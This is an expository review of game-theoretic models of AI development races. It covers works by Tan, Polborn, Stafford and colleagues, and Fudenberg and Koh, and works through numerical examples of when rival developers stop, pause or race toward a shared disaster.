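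Even if the rival is certain to deploy eventually, the disaster term can still affect a player's choice when the player's own haste adds to the risk. In Tan's model, p rises with the time spent on safety research, but he compares the two players' payoffs only at the moment of deployment and leaves the value of waiting to future work. Suppose that V is 40, that B will deploy in two years if A waits, and that two more years of research would cut the chance of disaster by a third, from 20% to about 13%. At D = 200, A expects −18 from deploying now and −27 from waiting, so it deploys. At D = 1,000, it expects −178 from deploying now and −133 from waiting, so it waits, even though it knows that B will win. A switches from deploying to waiting when D is about 330.

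Tan shows that a player also has more incentive to deploy first if it thinks its own AGI is safer than its rival's. The added incentive, which he calls the saviour premium, equals D multiplied by the difference between the two probabilities of safety. It is the worse-winner claim in algebraic form. At V = 40 and D = 1,000, a player who thinks its AGI is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's 70% gains 122 by leading, compared with 22 if it thought both were equally safe. If it instead thinks its rival's AGI is 85% likely to be safe, it is better off by 28 letting the rival win.

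### Changing the payoffs

Tan doubts that voluntary pauses would work, because they leave the payoffs unchanged. That is a good objection in a prisoner's dilemma, but in a stag hunt an agreement can work without changing the payoffs, as long as each side believes the other will keep it. His prediction that a limited disaster would not slow the race also depends on the race being a prisoner's dilemma. Such a disaster might convince both sides that D is larger than they had thought, which could turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

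Tan's own remedies are to share the prize and to penalize the leader for unsafe deployment. A penalty that falls only on the leader does not cancel out, as a loss shared by both players does. His formula sets the penalty at 2D, where D is each player's loss from the disaster, because a planner who cared about both players would count that loss twice. With D at 200, the penalty is 400. Tan concedes that no company or state could post a bond of twice the loss from global ruin, though he thinks a smaller one would still help.

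In the formula, the leader pays the penalty only if the AGI proves unsafe. But in the scheme he describes, the leader forfeits its deposit for deploying without a safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. Because that loss is certain, a deposit of 80 would have the same effect in the example as a penalty of 400. The scheme may therefore be somewhat more practical than he suggests, although the deposit could still be enormous.

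The alternative is to guarantee the follower a share of the prize, 44% in the example. This is close to Reinganum's result that firms slow down when imitation is more profitable.

### Recklessness by degrees

In Polborn's 2025 model, the most reckless player determines the risk for everyone. It is always an equilibrium for everyone to be as reckless as possible, because one player's caution would then make nobody safer, so the disaster term cancels out of each player's decision. But when all the players are equally careful, a player that loosens its restrictions raises the risk for itself as well as the others. The disaster term then does not cancel, and a more careful equilibrium may exist.

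Whether it does depends on how decisive a small technological advantage is. In Polborn's model, a player's chance of winning is proportional to its strength raised to a power a. In his numerical example, the risk of disaster rises in proportion to how loose the restrictions are. With two players, the risk in the most careful equilibrium is

1 / (1 + 4(1 + v/2)/(av)),

where v is the value of winning relative to the harm of a disaster, provided that the technology can be at least that dangerous. Suppose winning is worth a tenth as much as avoiding disaster. If a = 3, so that being 1% stronger adds about 0.75 percentage points to a player's chance of winning, the risk is 6.7%. If a = 30, it is 42%. A single developer would take no risk at all, since it would win anyway.

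In this example, making the disaster twice as bad lowers the risk from 6.7% to 3.5% when a = 3, and from 42% to 27% when a = 30. The prospect of a shared disaster therefore deters players, but not nearly enough when a small lead decides the contest. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, likewise found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. In Polborn's model, when players value winning differently, only the most eager one matters, because the others match its recklessness. A single developer who fears disaster less than the others could therefore make the rest less cautious.

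These results depend on players choosing once, at the same time, with no chance to learn more about the danger first. Polborn also assumes that loosening restrictions has no direct cost. If it required expensive investment, players might not loosen restrictions as far as possible, even in a very decisive contest.

Polborn opens with a case from 1942, when physicists working on the American atomic bomb worried that an explosion might set off a reaction that would destroy all life on Earth. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later said that he would have stopped if the calculated chance had been more than about three in a million. The calculated chance was slightly lower, and the work went on. Polborn calls such precision "pure fantasy", because the real uncertainty was whether the physicists had the right model. The episode is weak evidence that the risk of a shared catastrophe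 can deter, because Compton never had to act on his limit, but he was at least prepared to consider stopping during a war against a rival he feared.

### Waiting in order to learn

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper, models two states that can delay deploying a technology until they understand it better. Each state has a knowledge level from 1 to 3 and a fixed chance of moving up a level in each period. It can deploy nothing, deploy the most capable version it knows how to build, or, from level 2, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. More capable versions are more likely to win the race and to cause a disaster. A state that reaches level 3 can win without risk. Each state's payoff is −1 for a disaster, −e for losing and 0 for winning, where e is less than 1.

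Suppose both states are at level 2 and each expects the other to wait. Each has an even chance of winning in the end, so waiting has an expected cost of e/2. If one state deploys the weaker version, it ends the race in that period with probability w, which includes a probability d of causing a disaster. Deploying saves it we/2 on average and costs it d, so it waits as long as

we/2 ≤ d.

When w is 12.5% and d is 1%, a state waits if it thinks losing is at most 16% as bad as a disaster. The worse it thinks a disaster is compared with losing, the more likely it is to wait. The disaster term stays in the comparison because, if a state waits, both states keep learning until one of them can win safely.

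With somewhat more enmity, the states deploy the weaker version once neither is ahead, but a state that is behind still waits. If enmity is very high and the trailing state's technology has a reasonable chance of working, it risks deploying a version it barely understands. A race with a clear leader is then more dangerous than a close one. The leader may also take more risk to end the race before the trailing state causes a disaster.

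Stafford and colleagues give a numerical example in which greater danger makes states more cautious. Losing is 30% as bad as a disaster, and one state starts one level ahead. If deploying the most capable version has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster, both states deploy it at every stage. Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard holds back in the safest equilibrium. Above about 20%, both wait at first, and if the laggard catches up, they use only the weaker version. Making the most capable version safer can therefore raise the overall risk, because states become more willing to use it.

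Stafford and colleagues assume that waiting eventually produces a risk-free technology. This assumption strengthens the case for waiting and may be optimistic for AI, but they report largely similar results without it. Their two main findings, about safety improvements and frustrated laggards, also hold when a disaster harms only the state that caused it. So competition for the prize is enough to produce dangerous races in this model, even without Tan's shared disaster.

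The states in the model respond only to current knowledge levels, not to whether their rival showed restraint earlier, so neither can offer restraint in exchange for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), another preliminary paper, allows a bargain in which the laggard gives up a dangerous line of research in return for some of the leader's other discoveries. The leader has a reason to keep sharing because the laggard could start racing again. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, two firms that can see each other stop may both stop without exchanging anything.

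## How far do rivals go when each can see the other stop?

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh work out how far two rational firms would develop a dangerous technology if each could see immediately that the other had stopped. Both firms start at technology level zero and advance at the same speed. Each chooses only when to stop, and a firm that stops cannot restart. A firm's flow profit rises with its own level and falls with its rival's. After stopping, a firm keeps earning from the technology it already has.

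The danger is a transition risk, so the hazard drops to zero once both firms have stopped. Until then, the hazard depends on the frontier and never falls as the frontier advances. Disaster could, for example, strike when the frontier crosses some unknown level, so a frontier that nobody advances is safe.

### When it pays to go on

Suppose that a firm's rival has already stopped, and that the firm is deciding whether to advance for one more short period, dt. Advancing raises all its later profits by a proportion g × dt, where g is the rate at which its flow profit grows as it advances. There is also a probability λ × dt that a disaster wipes out all those profits, where λ is the hazard rate. The expected value of its future profits therefore changes by a proportion of about

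(g − λ) × dt.

The firm should keep advancing while g, the rate at which advancing raises profits, is greater than λ, the hazard rate, and stop once it is not. If advancing raises profits by 30% a year and the hazard is 20% a year, the firm continues. The threshold of about 1.5% a month in the earlier example of developers A and B came from the same comparison.

The discount rate does not appear in this rule, because the gain and the risk apply to the same stream of future profits. More patient firms would therefore not stop any sooner. Firms that already earn high margins would stop sooner, because the rule depends on the proportional gain in profits. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, two firms sell the same product and better technology cuts their costs. They stop earlier in a larger market, because further cost cuts add proportionally less to their profits.

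Under this rule, a firm considers only its next step. This is enough because Fudenberg and Koh assume that g − λ keeps falling as a firm advances past its stopped rival, so a step that is not worth taking now will not become worth taking later. People might doubt this assumption if they expect AI that can replace most workers to be far more profitable than anything less capable. A firm that expected this could rationally continue through a period when the hazard exceeded the immediate gain.

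### The upper and lower bounds

When both firms are still developing, each one's profit also depends on what the other does next. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the final frontier then lies between two bounds in every subgame-perfect equilibrium, though they do not predict a single stopping point.

The upper bound is the point where a firm would stop if it were level with its rival and always assumed that the rival would advance no further. Under the rule above, it would stop when the gain from pulling ahead no longer exceeded the hazard. Such a firm would be too optimistic during the race, because its rival would keep advancing and take back the market share that the firm hoped to win. The firms in the model do not make this mistake, but the frontier can still reach the upper bound.

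The lower bound is the point where a firm would stop if its rival had never left level zero. Fudenberg and Koh call this firm a monopolist. This bound requires a second assumption, that the proportional gain from advancing does not fall as the rival's level rises. The last firm to stop has a rival at level zero or above, so it has at least as much reason to continue as a monopolist would.

Both firms could plan to stop together before the frontier reaches the lower bound, but neither would keep to the plan. A firm that waited slightly longer could see the other stop and then continue alone with a permanent lead. Fudenberg and Koh keep both bounds in an August 2026 revision of the paper.

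### Why neither firm passes the upper bound

The proof works backwards from the last firm to stop. Suppose the frontier has reached the upper bound and B has already stopped, there or earlier. If B is level with A, A's gain from advancing does not exceed the hazard, and the gain is no larger if B is behind. A therefore stops immediately.

Now suppose both firms reach the upper bound and are still developing. If A stops, B will see it. B will then be the last active firm, so by the previous step it will stop immediately too. A can therefore end the hazard by stopping, without falling behind B.

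If A goes on instead, its best case is that B advances no further. Even then, by the definition of the upper bound, going on is not worth the risk. If B also advances, A's profit is lower, and if B is still developing after A stops, the hazard lasts longer. A therefore does better to stop now. The same reasoning works for any number of firms, since each knows that the others would stop once it had stopped.

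Past the upper bound, a firm cannot justify racing by saying that its rival will not slow down, because the rival would stop as soon as it saw the firm stop. The rival's threat to continue regardless would not be credible.

This proof relies on stopping being permanent. Once A has stopped, B knows that A will never catch up, so it has no reason to extend its lead as a precaution. If A could restart, B might keep going in case A did, and A could no longer rely on B to stop. Fudenberg and Koh accept that the upper bound does not hold if firms can restart. By threatening to resume racing, firms could push the frontier past the bound or enforce a much earlier stop. Fudenberg and Koh study something closer to the second case in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. The pause that Hassabis endorsed at Davos would have been reversible, so the proof does not apply to it directly.

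The proof also requires B to notice the stop immediately, and A to be sure that B is rational. Fudenberg and Koh relax both assumptions later in the paper.

### Stopping together or apart

Only two patterns are possible in equilibrium. Either both firms stop together at the upper bound (the bunched pattern), or they stop at different times, both short of that bound (the spread pattern).

In equilibrium, one firm never stops early while the other goes to the upper bound. The firm that stopped early would do better to wait until the upper bound too, because either its rival would stop first, leaving it ahead, or the two would stop together.

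A firm that stops first falls behind, because its rival keeps advancing for a while, but it may also get its rival to stop sooner. A rival that is already well ahead gains little market share by advancing further, so it stops at a lower hazard than it would accept in a close race. When this effect is strong enough, stopping first is worthwhile and the firms stop at different times.

The firm that stops second always earns at least as much as the one that stops first, so each would prefer the other to stop first. To show that an equilibrium exists, Fudenberg and Koh assign one firm to stop first and let it choose its best date. The model does not cover how the firms would decide which of them stops first.

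### A race with numbers

One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples is a contest in which a firm at level x with a rival at level y has a flow profit of

A₀ × exp(βx) × exp(γx) / (exp(γx) + exp(γy)).

The first part is a prize that grows with the firm's own technology at rate β. The fraction is the firm's share of the prize, and γ measures how strongly that share depends on being ahead. The hazard at frontier t is λ₀ × exp(κt).

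The calculations below use these formulas with β = 0.3, γ = 1, λ₀ = 0.2 and κ = 0.4. Fudenberg and Koh chose these values for illustration, not as estimates of the risk from AI. If time is measured in years, the hazard starts at 20% a year and doubles about every 21 months. The discount rate is 10% a year, and A₀ is set so that each firm earns $10 billion a year at the start.

When the firms are level, the gain from advancing is β + γ/2, or 80% a year. The larger prize accounts for 30 percentage points of this and the share taken from the rival for the other 50. The upper bound is where the hazard reaches 80%:

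t = ln(0.8/0.2) / 0.4 ≈ 3.5 years.

For the lower bound, the rival stays at zero, so as the firm advances, it gains less from taking the rival's share. The gain is then 0.3 + 1/(exp(t) + 1), which equals the hazard after about 1.9 years.

The cumulative hazard up to a frontier T is 0.5 × (exp(0.4T) − 1). At the upper bound, exp(0.4T) is 4, so the cumulative hazard is 1.5 and the probability of disaster is 1 − exp(−1.5), or 78%.

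The two firms could also agree to stop on the same date. They would stay level, so neither would take share from the other, and the only gain from continuing would be the 30% growth of the prize. They would therefore stop when the hazard reached 30%.

| Stopping point | Gain compared with the hazard | Years of development | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common date, best for both firms | 30% | 1.0 | 22% |
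| Lower bound | 43% | 1.9 | 44% |
| Upper bound | 80% | 3.5 | 78% |

With these numbers, the firms reach the upper bound. If A stops at the very beginning, B goes on to 1.9 years, and A's expected profits, valued at the start of the race, are only $21 billion. If A stops first at two years, B goes on until about 2.8 years and A's expected profits are $54 billion. If A waits and both stop at 3.5 years, they are $73 billion. Each firm's payoff from stopping first rises the longer it waits, up to the upper bound, so both stop there in every equilibrium.

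The race therefore ends because each firm can see the other stop, but it ends late. Each firm expects $73 billion from racing for three and a half years, compared with $105 billion if both stopped after one year and $100 billion if neither started. Both know this from the outset, but they cannot agree to stop earlier because either would gain by racing slightly longer than the other.

Even the lower bound is later than the date the two firms would choose together. The word "monopolist" is a little misleading in this example, because a rival stuck at level zero still has a share of the prize for the firm to take. A firm that already had the whole prize would stop after one year, as the two firms would if they acted together. All development after the first year is due to competition for market share.

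Stronger competition makes the outcome worse. If γ is 2 instead of 1, the upper bound rises to 4.7 years. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh construct for this case, the firm that goes first stops at about 3.9 years and the other at about 4.2. The frontier in this spread pattern is below the upper bound, but the probability of disaster is still 88%.

The bounds can also be much closer together. In their example of two firms that sell the same product, one set of numbers has a constant hazard of 50% per unit of time, a lower bound of 0.51 and an upper bound of 0.59. The firms stop at the upper bound, when the probability of disaster has reached about 25%. Competition causes all of this risk, because the firms would not start at all if they chose a common stopping date. Cutting both firms' costs together would not raise their profits fast enough to justify the hazard.

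### What the example leaves out

In the model, a disaster costs the firms only their future profits. The common stopping date is therefore best for the firms, but a public that valued its own survival would be unlikely to accept a 22% risk of extinction to reach it.

This problem is more obvious if the hazard in the contest example stays at 25% a year however far the frontier advances. The gain from going on is always at least 30%, so neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain, even though each can see everything the other does. The firms would make the same choice if they acted together, because each expects $200 billion in profits before the disaster and only $100 billion if both stop at the start. Seeing a rival stop helps only if the hazard eventually exceeds the gain from going on.

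Both firms also know the hazard exactly. If, in the original example, both instead believed it was half its true level, they would stop when they thought the probability of disaster had reached 80%. That would happen after 5.2 years, when the true probability would be 97%. Neither firm could detect the mistake from the other's conduct, because each would stop exactly when it should if its beliefs were correct.

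The hazard might also depend on how many firms are developing, for example if each firm's experiments could cause a disaster independently. Fudenberg and Koh cover this case in an online appendix, where the upper bound is the point at which the gain from advancing equals the hazard that one firm would create alone. If the hazard in the example fell by half whenever only one firm was developing, the upper bound would rise from 3.5 to 5.2 years. They suggest that the first firm to stop might encourage the other to race for longer, by making it safer to continue.

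### If the danger remains after development stops

The danger from AI could also be a state risk, meaning that it persists after development stops. For example, a model that can help someone build a biological weapon can still do so years after its developer stops improving it. Fudenberg and Koh take the term from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) and work out how the stopping rule changes under state risk.

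If the firms stop at a frontier with hazard λ, that hazard now lasts for ever. A permanent flow profit π is worth π/(r + λ), where r is the discount rate. Advancing slightly further raises π at the proportional rate g, but it also raises r + λ, at the proportional rate λ′/(r + λ), where λ′ is the rate at which the hazard grows as the frontier advances. A firm whose rival has stopped should therefore stop when

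g ≤ λ′/(r + λ).

With a transition risk, the firm compares its gain from going on with the hazard itself. With a state risk, it bears the existing hazard even if it stops, so it compares the gain only with the increase in the hazard. Even a very high hazard gives the firm no reason to stop if it does not grow, because λ′ is then zero.

A higher existing hazard even makes the firm more willing to add to it. Suppose the discount rate is 10%, and one more step would raise profits by 5% and add one percentage point to the permanent hazard. If the existing hazard is 1% a year, the sum r + λ rises from 11% to 12%, which lowers the value of a given profit flow by about 8%, so the firm does not take the step. If the existing hazard is 40%, the sum rises from 50% to 51% and the value falls by only about 2%, so the firm takes it.

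Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect. It reverses one of the main results for transition risk, where a uniformly higher hazard always brings both bounds forward. Warnings about AI could therefore backfire if they convinced developers that the danger was already severe but not that further progress would add much to it.

In the contest example, the hazard grows at 40% a year, so λ′ is 0.4λ. With a discount rate of 10%, the right-hand side of the new rule is 0.4λ/(0.1 + λ), which stays below 0.4 however high the hazard gets. The gain from advancing when the firms are level is 0.8, so the condition for the upper bound is never met, and the model has no limit on how far the frontier goes.

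This removes A's reason for stopping, which was that B would stop immediately too, but it does not prove that the firms would race for ever. With these numbers, B would continue for two to three years after seeing A stop, until its lead was so large that it had little more market share to gain. The hazard would grow throughout that time and never fall again. Stopping first is much less attractive when the rival takes so long to follow.

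The example is also harsh because the initial hazard of 20% a year is now permanent, which makes disaster certain eventually even if neither firm ever advances. A more realistic state risk might be close to zero for early systems and rise steeply at some later level. The condition could then be met at that level, since steep growth from a low starting point is what restrains firms under this rule.

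In the online appendix, Fudenberg and Koh prove that the new condition gives an upper bound for any number of firms, provided that the difference between g and λ′/(r + λ) keeps falling as a firm advances past its rivals. The proof uses the same backward induction as before. They do not extend the original lower bound or the original result that stops must be either spread or bunched.

In both versions of the model, more advanced technology never reduces the existing danger. In a 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that it can, because development may produce technical solutions and because a richer society is willing to spend more on safety. They conclude that if risky technology already exists, the rate of progress that minimises total risk is usually above zero and may be high. Their second reason involves a planner who spends the extra wealth on safety, which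 two firms competing for market share may not do. But the first reason could apply to a race, and it weakens the case for stopping permanently whenever further research could remove the remaining danger.

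## What if a stop is noticed late, or the rival may never stop?

In the second half of *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh drop, in turn, the assumptions that B sees A's stop immediately and that A is certain B is rational. They still assume that stopping is permanent.

### The cost of stopping unseen

When a firm stops, its rival now learns of it only after a random lag. In any short period dt, the news arrives with probability ω × dt, where ω is the news rate, so the average lag is 1/ω. At a news rate of 0.5 a year, the average lag is two years. The news is never false, but it does not reveal when the firm stopped. Until it arrives, the rival cannot tell whether the firm has stopped.

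A firm that stops first gives up its own growth. Until the rival learns of the stop, it keeps advancing, which reduces the first firm's profits and prolongs the hazard. Once both firms are past the upper bound, the rival stops as soon as it learns that the first firm has. The hazard then ends, and the first firm keeps its remaining profits.

Fudenberg and Koh compare the value of stopping first with the value of racing forever. In their example, a firm at level x with a rival at level y has flow profit proportional to exp(αx − βy). Profit grows at rate α with the firm's own progress and falls at rate β with its rival's. The hazard is a constant λ greater than α, so each firm wants to stop if it knows the other has stopped.

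The example sets the discount rate r at 0.1, λ at 1, α at 0.5 and β at 0.25. If time is measured in years, the chance of disaster within a year is 63%, which is extremely high. Suppose each firm currently earns $10 billion a year. If both race forever, each firm's expected profits are worth

10/(r + λ − α + β) = 10/0.85,

or $11.8 billion. If A stops and B never finds out, A's are worth 10/(r + λ + β), or $7.4 billion. If B finds out at rate ω, they are worth

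10 × (1 + ω/r)/(r + λ + β + ω).

This rises towards $100 billion as the news gets faster. It equals the value of racing forever when the news rate is

ω̄ = rα/(λ − α + β) = 0.05/0.75 = 1/15.

The threshold is therefore an average lag of 15 years. With a longer lag, A does better by racing than by stopping first, provided B would race until it heard that A had stopped. B is in the same position, so there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

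Fifteen years is a surprisingly long time for A to wait for B to respond when disaster strikes after one year on average. At that lag, B has only a one-in-16 chance of learning before a disaster that A has stopped. A is still willing to stop because racing forever is worth so little compared with the $100 billion each firm would get if both stopped.

More dangerous technology makes firms willing to accept a longer lag. The threshold rises to 35 years if λ is 2 instead of 1, and falls to about four years if α is 0.9, which makes racing more profitable. Patience also matters, although it did not affect when firms stopped under perfect observation. At a discount rate of 20%, the threshold is 7.5 years, because an impatient firm cares less about the safety it gains once its rival responds.

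Even when the lag is longer than the threshold, there are also equilibria in which both firms stop. If each expects the other to stop on a certain date, both can stop then without waiting for news, because a firm that believes its rival has stopped wants to stop too. Endless racing is therefore possible when news is slow, but not inevitable. An agreed date might be enough to prevent it, if each firm trusts the other to keep to it.

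### Holding out to stop second

When the lag is shorter than the threshold, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium of this example. But each would rather stop second. With an average lag of one month, the firm that stops first expects $90.6 billion, while a rival that stops as soon as it learns of this expects $96.0 billion.

The firms are therefore in a war of attrition, in which each waits for the other to stop first. While both race, each firm's expected profits fall by about $6 billion a month. That is more than the $5.4 billion it could gain by stopping second, so neither firm has a reason to hold out for long.

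As the news gets faster, the advantage of stopping second shrinks roughly in proportion to the lag, but the loss from delaying stays the same. Fudenberg and Koh use this to prove that, once the news is fast enough, the frontier's expected overshoot past the upper bound is at most of order 1/ω. Halving a short lag therefore roughly halves the largest expected overshoot.

But their guarantee is loose. With the example's numbers, it applies only if the average lag is below about 20 days. If the lag is one week, it limits the expected overshoot to about five months, and racing for that long would carry roughly a one-in-three chance of disaster. The true overshoot may be much smaller. The guarantee also requires the hazard to have an upper limit, so it does not cover the earlier contest example, in which the hazard grows without limit.

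### A rival that may never stop

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm might be a "crazy type", which never stops whatever it learns about its rival. A firm could behave this way without being irrational if it believed the hazard was lower than its gain from advancing.

The table shows what A can expect if the average lag is two years.

| Outcome | A's expected profits ($ billion) |
|---|---|
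| A and B both stop now | 100 |
| B stops now, and A races until it hears the news | 54.5 |
| A stops now, and B races until it hears the news | 32.4 |
| Both race forever | 11.8 |
| A stops now, and B never stops | 7.4 |

Suppose B is racing and, if rational, would stop only after hearing that A had stopped. If A stops first instead of racing forever, it gains about $20.7 billion if B is rational and loses $4.4 billion if B is crazy. A should therefore stop first if the odds that B is rational are at least 4.4/20.7, or 0.21, which is a probability of about 17%.

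A needs less trust if it expects a rational B to stop today without waiting for news. A could stop today as well, or it could race until it had proof that B had stopped. Stopping today is better by $45.5 billion if B is rational and worse by $4.4 billion if B is crazy. A therefore does better by stopping today if the odds that B is rational are above 0.096, a probability of about 9%.

These two thresholds produce three zones:

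- If each firm thinks the other is less than about 9% likely to be rational, both race until disaster in every equilibrium.
- Between about 9% and 17%, there is an equilibrium in which rational firms stop together immediately. There is also one in which they race forever, because neither will stop first.
- Above about 17%, stopping together is still an equilibrium, but certain endless racing is not.

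In the high-trust zone, two rational firms may still keep racing, each hoping the other will stop first. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the probability that they race forever is at most (0.21/r)², where r is the odds that a firm is rational. This limit is 24% if each firm is 30% likely to be rational, and 4% if each is 50% likely. The limit falls as trust rises because the race continues only if both firms hold out. If A expects a rational B to keep holding out, B's failure to stop is no evidence that B is crazy, and A has good reason to stop first and expect B to follow.

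The thresholds show when a firm does better by stopping, not when the firms are safe. A crazy firm never stops advancing, so in this example disaster is certain if either firm is crazy. If each firm is 50% likely to be rational, the chance of disaster is at least 75%, and if each is 90% likely to be rational, it is still at least 19%.

The thresholds are also low because the hazard is so high. When racing is nearly worthless, a firm has little to lose by stopping alone. Suppose instead that the hazard is 10% a year, and that α and β are also a tenth of their original values. The lag threshold is still 15 years, but with a two-year lag, A now loses $12.7 billion by stopping first if B is crazy and gains $25.6 billion if B is rational. It should stop first only if B is at least 33% likely to be rational. Below 33%, both firms race until disaster in every equilibrium, and the middle zone disappears.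 (This milder version also satisfies the model's stated condition that r exceed α − β, which the original numbers break, though the formulas used here do not seem to need it.)

All these figures count only lost profits. Suppose, in the original example, that A also counts a disaster as a loss of $100 billion. If B is crazy, this loss cancels out of A's choice, as it did in Tan's model, because the hazard is the same whether or not A stops. If B is rational, the loss affects the choice, because A's stop can lead B to stop and so end the hazard. The probability of B being rational that A needs before it will stop first then falls from 17% to about 8%, and it would fall further if A counted a disaster as a larger loss.

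### How better monitoring can hurt

Learning of a stop sooner makes it more attractive to stop first, because the rival follows sooner. But it also reduces the downside of racing until there is proof that the rival has stopped. A firm that would have stopped on an agreed date may now prefer to wait for that proof. If both firms wait, neither stops, so neither gets the proof it is waiting for.

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with odds of 0.09, which is a probability of about 8% that a rival is rational. With the original numbers, the average lag then has the following effects:

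| Average detection lag | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Longer than about 2.3 years | Rational firms can stop together, but can also race forever |
| About 7 months to 2.3 years | Both firms race until disaster |
| Shorter than about 7 months | Certain endless racing is no longer an equilibrium, because stopping first pays |

Cutting the lag from three years to one would therefore remove the only equilibrium in which rational firms stop. Cutting it to one month would make stopping possible again, but one firm would have to stop first, because each would still rather wait for proof that the other had stopped than stop at the same time.

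This example exaggerates the practical importance of the effect. If each firm is only 8% likely to be rational, both are rational less than 1% of the time, so disaster is more than 99% likely whatever the lag. The effect matters more in the milder version, with a hazard of 10% a year. If each firm in that version is 40% likely to be rational, lags between about 3.3 and 8.9 years leave only endless racing. Shorter lags help. The result is therefore a reason to worry about monitoring that improves from very slow to slow, but little reason to oppose monitoring that would reveal a stop within months. It is uncertain whether anyone could build such monitoring, and hidden models would make it harder. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that rivals cannot see a firm's internal progress until it deploys the result.

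Monitoring and trust can each make up for some lack of the other, but only to a point. In the original example, stopping first isn't worthwhile if the rival takes longer than 15 years on average to notice, however much the firm trusts it. Even if the rival notices instantly, a firm should stop first only if the rival is at least 5% likely to be rational. In the milder version, that minimum is 23%.

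### Knowing how capable a rival is

In *Racing to Ruin*, firms know how advanced an active rival is but may not know whether it has stopped. Emery-Xu and colleagues instead study uncertainty about how capable a rival is, and find that revealing capabilities can raise or lower the risk of disaster. Competitors who learn they are far apart in capability compete less, while those who learn they are close cut corners on safety.

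A preliminary draft of their paper, Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, explains when each effect is stronger. The model has two players and adds luck to *Racing to the Precipice*. A player's performance is again its capability minus its safety level. But a player whose performance is ahead by d now wins with probability

1/(1 + exp(−md)),

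where m measures how decisive a lead is. In Armstrong and colleagues' original model m is infinite, so the smallest lead guarantees victory.

In one simulation with high enmity, public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only if m is above about 6. At that value, a player with a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time, on a scale where moving from no precautions to complete safety reduces a player's lead by 1. When m is lower, public knowledge is safer because cutting corners is less likely to change the winner, and players who can see that they are far apart quickly become more careful. Players who know only their own capability can't see that the race is one-sided, so they are slower to give up risky choices. The exact threshold comes from a single set of assumptions, but the simulation shows that Armstrong and colleagues' warning about public information depends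 partly on how little luck there is in their model.

One of their results still holds after the change. The risk is lowest, or tied for lowest, when players do not know even their own capability. This is of limited use to real developers, who cannot easily forget what they know about their own systems.

The draft also drops the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter. If the loser's system can cause harm too, each player has an incentive to rely on the other's caution. When enmity is 0.9 and neither player knows either side's capability, counting both players' precautions equally, instead of only the winner's, lowers the safety level each chooses by 45%, unless safety is already at its maximum. When players know their own capability, the weaker ones, who tend to lose, also cut more corners than the stronger ones.

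Emery and colleagues argue that the United States put development of the atomic bomb ahead of safety partly because it did not know how far Germany had got with its own. But they cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the American project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. Better information about a rival may therefore not be enough to slow a project that has other reasons to continue.

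As in *Racing to the Precipice*, players cannot respond to each other's restraint, so these results do not show how a developer would react to news that a rival had stopped. In practice, an inspection that revealed a rival's restraint might also reveal its capability. A developer that learned it had a long lead would probably be reassured. One that learned its lead was very short might become more willing to take risks, even if its rival had stopped but could resume.

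### Racing now and refusing to respond

Under Fudenberg and Koh's results, a developer has a good reason to keep racing if it believes that its rival is unlikely to respond to a stop, or would notice it too late. The rival's racing now is a much weaker reason. In the equilibrium where nobody stops, rational and crazy firms behave identically, so watching its rival race doesn't change A's odds that the rival is crazy.

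Silence does become informative if A had reason to expect a rational B to stop. Suppose the two firms had agreed on a date to stop, the date passed, and A heard nothing about B stopping for much longer than the usual lag. A should then think it more likely that B is crazy.

The objection can hold even if the rival might stop. In the milder version with a two-year lag, A should keep racing even if it thinks there is a 30% chance that B would stop too. But A would need evidence that the chance is that low, including evidence of how quickly B would learn that A had stopped.

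A's belief about its rival can also be wrong and still justify racing. Two rational firms might each think there is only a 5% chance that the other is rational. In both versions of the example with a two-year lag, they would race until disaster, although either would have stopped if it had learned that the other had stopped.

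## Can rivals slow to the pace of safety research?

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (September 2026), Fudenberg and Koh work out when two profit-maximising firms would keep to the pace of safety research, as Amodei wants, without a government making them. Each firm can choose any speed from zero (pausing) to one (racing) and change it at any time. In their *Racing to Ruin*, the only change a firm can make is to stop for good.

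The safety threshold is the highest capability that safety research can currently keep safe. It rises at a fixed speed g between zero and one, where one is the speed of a racing firm. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a hazard that depends on the size of the gap and never falls as the gap widens. This hazard is a state risk, meaning that it lasts as long as the frontier is above the threshold, so a pause removes it only once safety research has caught up.

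As in the earlier example with a detection lag, a firm with capability x whose rival has capability y earns a flow profit of

exp(αx − βy).

Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm's own progress raises its profit at a higher rate (α) than its rival's progress lowers it (β), so both firms earn more when they advance together. They also assume that development has no direct cost.

### What racing gains and what it risks

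Suppose both firms are at the threshold. If both pace, they move at speed g, face no danger, and their profits grow at rate g(α − β). A firm that races instead adds 1 − g to its speed. If its rival keeps pacing, this adds (1 − g)α to the growth rate of its profit. If the rival races too, each firm's profit growth rate rises by only (1 − g)(α − β).

In return the firms accept a hazard, which may change as the frontier moves further beyond the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh reduce it to a single number, the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make joint racing from the threshold worth as much as it is under the actual hazard. It can also be read as an average of the hazards the firms would meet during the race, with more weight on dates that contribute more to expected profits. If the hazard is the same everywhere above the threshold, the effective hazard equals that hazard.

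In one of their examples α is 2, β is 1, the discount rate r is 3, g is 1/2 and the effective hazard is 0.9. For each unit of current flow profit, joint pacing is worth

1/(r − g(α − β)) = 1/2.5 = 0.40

to each firm, and joint racing is worth

1/(r − (α − β) + 0.9) = 1/2.9 = 0.345.

The unit of time is arbitrary. If the discount rate of 3 stands for 10% a year, one unit is 30 years and the effective hazard is 3% a year.

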